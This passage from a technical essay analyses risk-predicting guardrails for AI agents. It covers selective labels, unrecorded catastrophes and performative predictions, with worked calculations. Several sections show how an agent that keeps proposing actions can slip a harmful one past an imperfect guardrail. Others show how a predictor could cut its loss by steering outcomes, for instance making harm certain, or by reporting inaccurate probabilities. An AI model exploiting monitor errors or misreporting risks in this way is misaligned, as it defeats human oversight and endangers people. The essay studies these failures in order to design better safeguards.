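The main safety result of the 2026 paper concerns a different danger, a predictor that repeatedly understates risks in a way that lets a harmful plan succeed. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm, compared with always abstaining, by more than a system-wide limit. They assess this increase using the posterior, so the result does not cover hazards that are not evident in the data.

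They group possible predictors into bands with similar training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and let C be the largest factor by which training can increase that share within a band. Then

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

They argue that C should be small because training never rewards the predictor for the consequences of its answers, and that R should be small because serious harms require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a chatbot can gradually damage the mental health of 100 users only if the guardrail misjudges 100 critical replies to each user. If 1% of predictors in a band made each mistake independently, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that this figure is illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

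The paper explicitly excludes harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes due to limited data or computing power. The disappearance of the hundredfold rise could be such a mistake. If one wrongly approved action is enough to cause the harm, dangerous predictors may be common within a band, in which case the inequality still holds but R is no longer small.

A predictor with no hidden goal can also make mistakes that form a pattern. If it reported 0.000001 for every small probability, it would make all 10,000 mistakes for the same reason. If the true probabilities were all 0.0001, those mistakes would add only about 0.0001 to the total squared error. Bengio and colleagues note in an appendix that dangerous predictors may not be so rare if the harmful errors lie in directions where the loss is nearly flat. Squared error is nearly flat for small probabilities, so their argument is stronger for an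 objective that penalises relative errors.

A limit on each answer also does not limit the total risk. Ten answers that each double the odds of harm would all pass a tenfold limit, but together they could raise the odds 1,024-fold. The paper therefore has to assume separately that a guardrail using the exact posterior would keep the total within the system-wide limit.

### Agents that search for an action that passes

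An agent that can keep proposing actions until one passes will tend to find actions whose risk the predictor underestimates. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows more generally that even if every estimate is unbiased, the option with the best estimate will on average turn out worse than its estimate. In their example (quoted in *Optimizer's curse*, Effective Altruism Forum), three options are all worth exactly 0. If the estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85.

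*Decision System Engineering* (2026) calculates this bias by multiplying the size of the noise by a factor that grows with the number of candidates. For normally distributed noise, the factor is 0.85 for 3 candidates, 1.54 for 10 and 2.51 for 100. The paper also cites auction experiments in which groups of three or four bidders made some profit, while groups of six or seven lost money.

For a guardrail, suppose that every action an agent might propose would really raise the odds of harm 100-fold, and the limit is tenfold. Let the predictor's error in the base-10 logarithm of the rise be normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation s. An action passes if the predictor understates its rise by more than a factor of ten, which has probability Φ(−1/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of n actions passes is

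1 − (1 − Φ(−1/s))ⁿ.

| Actions tried | s = 0.2 (a factor of 1.6) | s = 0.33 (a factor of 2.2) | s = 0.5 (a factor of 3.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00003% | 0.13% | 2.3% |
| 10 | 0.0003% | 1.3% | 21% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 13% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.03% | 74% | over 99.9% |

A predictor with s = 0.5 would catch 98% of these actions in an ordinary test, but an agent with 100 attempts would usually get at least one through. If the agent chose the action with the lowest predicted rise out of 100, that prediction would typically be about 6-fold when the true rise was 100-fold. The predictor overestimates as often as it underestimates, but choosing the lowest prediction favors underestimates.

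A stricter limit helps if the predictor is accurate enough. At s = 0.33, the limit must drop from 10-fold to about 3.8-fold to keep the chance of a failure below 1% over 1,000 attempts. The guardrail would then block about 4% of harmless actions instead of 0.1%. At s = 0.5, even a limit just above zero would leave a 3% chance of failure.

Another option is to add a second check. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining the Scientist AI's predictions with other, partly independent controls. If two guardrails each had s = 0.5 and fully independent errors, using both instead of one would reduce the chance that one of 100 actions passed from 90% to 5%. Two models trained on similar data would probably share many errors, so the real benefit would be smaller.

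These calculations treat the search as random. The predictor would make mostly the same error on slight variations of one action, which would help the guardrail. An agent that had learned where the predictor goes wrong could need far fewer attempts. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) lists this as an open problem. The 2025 proposal by Bengio and colleagues requires the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it checks, and includes extra computation at run time as a defence.

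Good average accuracy does not solve the problem. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that when developers use a model's predictions to choose and evaluate a policy, the predicted benefits can be large and spurious even if the model is accurate and well calibrated, the data come from random assignment, and the evaluation uses separate samples.

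The usual statistical remedy is Bayesian. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, Smith and Winkler used a hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which pulls extreme estimates towards more typical values. If a posterior is exact and accounts for how the agent found the action, it already includes this correction, and a search can exploit only the predictor's departures from that posterior. Suppose dangerous actions raise the odds of harm 100-fold, other actions leave them unchanged, and a predictor with s = 0.5 estimates a fivefold rise for a proposed action. If 1% of the agent's proposals are dangerous, this one has a 0.09% chance of being dangerous. If the agent is looking for dangerous actions and half of its proposals are dangerous, the chance is 8%.

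### The average hypothesis and the worst plausible one

Even an exact posterior average can underestimate the true probability of harm. In their 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues imagine a committee whose members hold different theories, all equally consistent with the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. The average of their predictions could be lower than the correct one, whereas the highest prediction is always at least as high.

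Not all theories are equally plausible, so a guardrail needs a way to ignore far-fetched ones. Suppose three hypotheses remain:

| Hypothesis | Posterior weight | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.0001 |
| 2 | 9% | 0.001 |
| 3 | 1% | 0.5 |

The average probability of harm is about 0.0052, so a guardrail with a 1% limit would allow the action, even though it causes harm half the time if hypothesis 3 is true. We cannot infer this from the average, and, as shown earlier, no loss that compares reports with single outcomes can recover how the probability of harm varies across hypotheses.

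The cautious method ranks the hypotheses by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least κ times the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. The guardrail's bound is the highest probability of harm among the hypotheses kept. At κ = 0.1 the method keeps only the first hypothesis, and the bound is 0.0001. At κ = 0.05 it also keeps the second, and the bound is 0.001. At κ = 0.005 it keeps all three, and the bound is 0.5. So if κ is too large, the cautious bound can be far lower than the average.

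Bengio and colleagues prove that if κ is less than δ times the prior weight of the true hypothesis, then with probability at least 1 − δ the bound is never below the true probability of harm, for all times and actions simultaneously. As long as the true hypothesis is among those kept, an agent therefore can't defeat an exact version of the guardrail by searching for an action whose harm the bound underestimates. A neural network that only approximates the bound would again make errors that the agent could find.

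The condition can require a very small κ. In the experiment, 1,024 hypotheses had equal prior weights, so 95% confidence would need κ below 0.00005. Each episode lasted up to 25 rounds. In each round, an agent chose one of ten options with uncertain rewards, and any reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the episode. The experiment included 10,000 episodes with each guardrail.

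With κ close to 0, the cautious guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. With κ close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed much like the posterior-average guardrail, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The posterior-average guardrail prevented all explosions when the limit was low but allowed many when the limit was higher. Even a guardrail that knew the true probabilities allowed many explosions at a limit of 0.1, since 25 actions that each carry a 10% risk have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion.

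The experiment shows the trade-off, but its 1,024 hypotheses are few enough to check one by one. Bengio and colleagues say that for a realistic world model, approximating the set of plausible hypotheses would be much harder than approximating the posterior. They also have no general limit on how much the bound overstates risk, because a simple theory can fit all the data and still classify harmless actions as harmful.

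The 2026 design uses the average, but its log-odds limit gives unlikely hypotheses more influence than a 1% limit would. If the probability of harm from abstaining is 0.000001 under all three hypotheses in the table, the action raises the average about 5,200-fold, and the guardrail blocks it. This again requires the predictor to report the risk of abstaining accurately. A predictor with a tolerance of 0.001 could report 0.001 instead of 0.000001. The action would then appear to raise the risk only fivefold and would pass a tenfold limit.

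## When the outcome goes unobserved or depends on the report

The ideal limit assumes that the outcomes in the data come from a fair sample of the cases the system will face, and that the report does not change the outcome. Deployed systems often break these assumptions. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) point out in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that McCarthy made the second assumption explicit in 1956. A guardrail can break both, because its reports determine which actions go ahead, and a blocked action has no outcome to learn from.

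### Actions that nobody tries

Let O be 1 if someone observes the outcome and 0 otherwise. Minimizing squared error on the observed cases recovers P(I = 1 | x, O = 1), where I indicates harm. This equals P(I = 1 | x) only if harmful and harmless outcomes are equally likely to be observed among cases with the same input.

Suppose 1,000 requests look identical to a system, but a human reviewer with more context can tell them apart. The reviewer blocks 200 requests, 80 of which would have caused harm. Of the 800 that go ahead, 8 cause harm. An ideal system trained on the permitted requests reports a 1% probability of harm, which is correct for requests that pass the review. But if the developer removes the reviewer because of this low figure, 88 of the 1,000 requests will cause harm, a rate of 8.8%.

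Researchers call this the problem of *selective labels*. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that banks never learn whether rejected applicants would have repaid their loans, so an error rate measured on the available data covers only accepted applicants.

A guardrail that understates the risk of some kind of action lets the action go ahead, and the harm eventually shows up in the data. If it overstates the risk, it blocks the action, so no data can correct the mistake. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) describes a similar loop in systems that suppress candidate actions with low predicted value. Retraining on the permitted actions can also make a guardrail too permissive. If none of them caused harm, a model that assigns zero risk to every action has zero training loss, even if the guardrail was right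 to block the others.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, show how badly retraining can go wrong even when predictions have no effect on anyone. In their example, every loan applicant would repay. The lender's model gives a repayment probability of σ(θx), where σ is the sigmoid function, x is 1 for 10% of applicants and −1 for the rest, and θ can range from 0 to some maximum. With data on everyone, the best θ is 0, which gives every applicant a 50% chance of repaying. With data only on accepted applicants, who all have x = 1, the best θ is the maximum. If the maximum is 5, the model gives accepted applicants a 99.3% chance of repaying and rejected applicants a 0.7% chance.

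### Correcting for the missing cases

One remedy is to let each blocked action go ahead with a known probability e and give it a weight of 1/e in the loss. With e = 5% in the review example, about 10 of the 200 blocked requests would go ahead and about 4 would cause harm. Each counts 20 times, so the estimate is

(8 + 4 × 20) / (800 + 10 × 20) = 8.8%.

This removes the bias if every action has some chance of going ahead and the developer sets the exception rate independently of the system's predictions.

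But the exceptions cause real harm. Estimating a rare probability to within 10% takes about 100 harms, as shown earlier, so this method is unacceptable for catastrophes. Making exceptions rarer only spreads those harms over a longer period. Hudson (2024) adds in *Joint Scoring Rules* that people often can't commit to taking a terrible action at random, however small the probability.

Without exceptions, a full correction needs assumptions about how the selection works. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) assumes that selection is random among cases with the same recorded information, and that every kind of case has a real chance of being observed. The first assumption fails because the reviewer uses information that the system lacks. The second fails when a guardrail blocks everything above a fixed limit.

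A weaker assumption gives a range instead of a single estimate. Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, limits how far the odds of an outcome can differ between hidden and observed cases with the same input. In the review example, the odds of harm among permitted requests are 1 to 99. Different limits give these ranges:

| Largest allowed ratio of odds | Harm among blocked requests | Harm among all requests |
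|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 0.1–9.2% | 0.8–2.6% |
| 100 | 0.01–50% | 0.8–10.9% |
| No limit | 0–100% | 0.8–20.8% |

The true ratio is 66, so a limit of 10 gives a range that excludes the true value. More data of the same kind would not reveal the error, so the limit has to come from other knowledge.

Mansouri uses such limits to bound the expected shortfall of a predictor's errors, and also identifies which hidden outcomes are most worth recovering. In tests on loans with known repayments, revealing a chosen 16% of the hidden outcomes removed a median of 61% of the estimated ambiguity at a fixed loss threshold, compared with 16% when the same share was revealed at random. This helps when the outcome exists somewhere, such as in another hospital's records, but a blocked action has no outcome to recover.

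Valdrighi and colleagues build similar ranges into training. For rejected cases, their method uses a loss at least as high as the worst expected loss that the range allows. They prove that the resulting model stays close to the one trained on all outcomes if few cases are rejected or the ranges are narrow.

Another option is to predict a proxy event. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses experts' judgements about patients whose recovery nobody could observe because of earlier treatment decisions. For an AI agent, the proxy could be harm in a simulation, or an early step such as disabling a safeguard. To convert the probability of the proxy into a probability of harm, we need to know how often harm follows the proxy, and we cannot learn that from the data if nobody has let the harm happen.

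### Catastrophes that leave no record

The harm itself can also prevent anyone from recording the outcome. Let s be the probability that a harmful outcome enters the data, and assume that harmless ones always do. The ideal report q then satisfies

q/(1 − q) = s × p/(1 − p),

which has the same form as the earlier formula for rebalanced data. Consider an agent that causes harm in 1% of 100,000 runs, where 90% of the harms destroy the logs. The surviving data contain 100 harms and 99,000 harmless runs, so the ideal report is about 0.1%, ten times too low.

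If the developer knows s, they can correct the report by dividing its odds by s. Otherwise, they can keep a list of all runs somewhere the harm can't reach and predict the event "harm or no record". In this example, the event's frequency is (100 + 900)/100,000 = 1%. This overstates the risk if some logs disappear for reasons unrelated to harm, but it includes the harms that destroyed their own logs.

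Neither method works for a catastrophe that would end data collection. Any dataset available for training contains no such catastrophe, whatever its true probability, so the probability recovered from the data is conditional on survival and equals zero. Near misses are also underrepresented in the record. If 10% of years bring a crisis and half of all crises are fatal, crises occur in only 0.05/0.95, or about 5%, of the years that people survive.

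### Lower error through predictable outcomes

If the system can influence the outcome, it can reduce its expected loss without becoming more accurate. As shown earlier, an ideal report's expected squared error is the outcome's variance, which is p(1 − p) for a yes/no event. This peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5 and falls to zero at p = 0 and p = 1, so making the event rarer lowers the loss when p is below 0.5, and making it more likely lowers the loss when p is above 0.5. A large enough change in either direction also lowers it. If harm has a probability of 0.4, preventing it and guaranteeing it both reduce the expected loss from 0.24 to zero.

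The same problem arises when the target is the amount of harm. Action B, with its small chance of a harm of 1,000, has a variance of 99.99. A certain harm of 1,000 has zero variance, so it gives a lower expected loss even though its mean is 10,000 times as high. Other strictly proper scores also favour extreme probabilities. Hudson warns that in the worst case this could threaten human survival, because "a dead human is much more predictable than a live one".

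The report may itself be the means of influence. Researchers call such predictions *performative*. Let f(q) be the probability of the event after the system reports q. The expected Brier score is

(q − f(q))² + f(q)(1 − f(q)).

An accurate report, q = f(q), makes the first term zero, but another report may reduce the second term by more. Setting the derivative to zero gives

q − f(q) = f′(q)(q − ½).

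When the report affects the outcome, the report that minimizes expected loss is generally inaccurate. For example, suppose a report of q makes the probability of harm f(q) = 0.2 + 0.2(q − 0.2), so that each percentage point added to the report adds 0.2 points to that probability. A report of 20% is accurate and has an expected loss of 0.16. The best report is 10%, which makes the true probability 18% and has an expected loss of 0.154. If warnings make people more careful instead, so that the slope is −0.2, the best report is about 24% and the true probability is 19%.

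For rare harms, zero can be the best report even if the report has very little influence on the outcome. If the accurate report is 0.0001, a slope of 0.0002 is enough. However, the incentive to report zero is weak, because doing so lowers the expected loss by only about 10⁻⁸.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper's AI system that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. Under the paper's formula for how readers respond, predictions of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be accurate. But the system gets its lowest expected Brier score by predicting that a run is certain, which makes the true probability of a run 94.6%. The expected score is then 0.054, compared with 0.09 for an accurate prediction of 10%.

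### Fitting past outcomes and optimising the effect

A system fitted to a fixed dataset has no incentive to influence the outcome, because its reports can't change outcomes that have already happened. For each case, the slope of the squared error is 2(q − y). If the data came from a period when the system reported q, this averages to 2(q − f(q)). A procedure that also optimises the report's effect on the outcome adds f′(q)(1 − 2q) to the slope, and this term creates the incentive.

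Repeated retraining on new outcomes leaves that term out. In the first example, where the slope of f is 0.2, a system that first reports 50% moves to 26%, then 21.2%, then 20.24%, and approaches the accurate 20%. The 20% report is *performatively stable*, meaning it is the best response to the outcomes it produces. The 10% report is *performatively optimal*, meaning it has the lowest loss once its effects on the outcome are included. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, with a strictly proper score, every stable report is accurate.

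An accurate report can still cause harm. In the bank example, retraining moves the prediction to 10% if it starts below 60% and to 90% if it starts above. A first prediction above 60% can therefore cause a run, even though nothing in the training favours one.

Developers can also introduce the incentive by accident. Hudson notes that a model might search for the prediction with the best expected score, or competition might favour models whose predictions influence events. If a company deploys 20 versions of a predictor and keeps the one with the lowest error, it may select for influence even if it trained each version on fixed data. Bengio and colleagues exclude such selection from the Scientist AI design by never using the consequences of deployed predictions as a training signal.

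### Scores that allow for influence

Changing the score solves only part of the problem. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper score, there is some form of influence under which an accurate report is not the best one, even if only one accurate report exists. In 948 simulations with five possible outcomes, the average distance between the best report and the resulting probabilities was 0.10. For yes/no events, Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had already found a simple class of scores that discourages manipulation. Oesterheld and colleagues construct scores for these events that make the error as small as desired if there is a known limit on the slope of f. But the penalties then vary enormously across the range, so a system might learn to be accurate near 2/3 and much less accurate near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, they prove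 that no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small for every influence within a given limit.

Sometimes no accurate report exists. Boeken and colleagues give the example of forecasting the probability of a Covid-19 outbreak. If a forecast above 50% leads to social distancing that prevents the outbreak, and any other forecast leads to an outbreak, every forecast is wrong. Predicting what happens with and without distancing solves this, as long as the forecast affects the outbreak only through the decision on distancing.

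But conditional predictions bring back the problem of missing outcomes. Hudson describes an example from Othman and Sandholm in which a user wants the action most likely to succeed. One action succeeds 50% of the time and the other 25%. Under log loss, an honest system has an expected loss of 0.69, because the user picks the first action. If the system claims that the first action succeeds only 20% of the time, the user picks the second and the expected loss falls to 0.56. Nobody tries the first action, so the false prediction is never scored.

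Hudson proposes scoring two or more predictors against each other by subtracting the others' average score from each predictor's own. Steering the user towards a predictable action then gives no advantage, because it raises the other scores too. Hudson proves that, if all predictors know the true probabilities, the user can identify the best action and get honest predictions about it. Honest predictions about other actions require some chance of trying them, but the user can exclude any unacceptable ones. In a simulation with eight actions, ordinary training made predictions more accurate for the chosen actions but less accurate overall, while the competitive method improved both.

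Boeken and colleagues propose scoring an unbiased estimate of the regret, which leaves out the variance. For example, if two independent outcomes Y₁ and Y₂ follow the same report q, then (q − Y₁)(q − Y₂) has a mean of (q − f(q))², so every accurate report has an expected penalty of zero. Such pairs are rare for serious harms, which is also a problem when estimating uncertainty about p.

### Scoring only unread reports

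Armstrong suggested hiding the report whenever it counts towards the score. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) develops this for an *oracle*, an AI system that only answers questions. In a small random share of cases, an erasure event E hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic process later scores it against the outcome. In all other cases people read the answer, but the oracle's reward is always zero. The best report of a quantity Y is therefore E[Y | E], its mean given that nobody reads the report. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains that this removes the incentive for self-fulfilling predictions, because what happens after people read an answer does not affect the reward.

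The report can still be wrong about what happens once people read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a prediction, the profit became 70% of its original value plus 60% of the prediction, so a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 if people read a prediction of 6. The error approached zero for unread predictions but not for those that people read. For warnings, it may be more useful to predict what would happen if no one read the report. As *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out, people who ask about future risks want to prevent them, so they want the predictions not to come true.

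One reader objected that the proposal amounts to ordinary supervised learning with the output hidden during data collection. It therefore reveals only what a system trained for this purpose expects, not what a system pursuing some other goal expects.

Erasure also doesn't stop an agent from influencing the outcome by other routes. In reply to the objection, Armstrong pointed out that an agent rewarded with −(q − y)² would try to reduce the variance of y. The alternative reward 2qy − q² has the same best report, because it differs only by y², which doesn't depend on q. But its expected value at that report is p², so if y = 1 means harm, the agent gains by making harm more likely.

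For catastrophes, erasure has the same drawback as random exceptions. Nobody can use a hidden warning to prevent the harm, and the warning can be scored only if the scoring process survives that harm.

Very small probabilities also cause trouble when a system is asked what would follow from a particular random message. Armstrong's follow-up post, *True answers from AI: miraculous hypotheses*, notes that a random process has only about a 10⁻³⁸ chance of producing a given 18-character message. If there were even a 10⁻³⁶ chance that some unknown agent controlled the process and would send that message, that explanation would account for 99% of the probability of seeing it. The system's answer would then mostly describe a world with such an agent.

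Shortening the list of possible messages reduces the problem. A choice among 30 companies needs only 5 bits, so each message has a probability of 1/32. The developer can also ask for the probabilities of the most and least likely messages, which should be equal. A large difference is a warning sign. But if the developer asks what would follow from a message that starts a nuclear war, that message must remain possible, and making it rare enough to feel safe reintroduces the problem of tiny probabilities.
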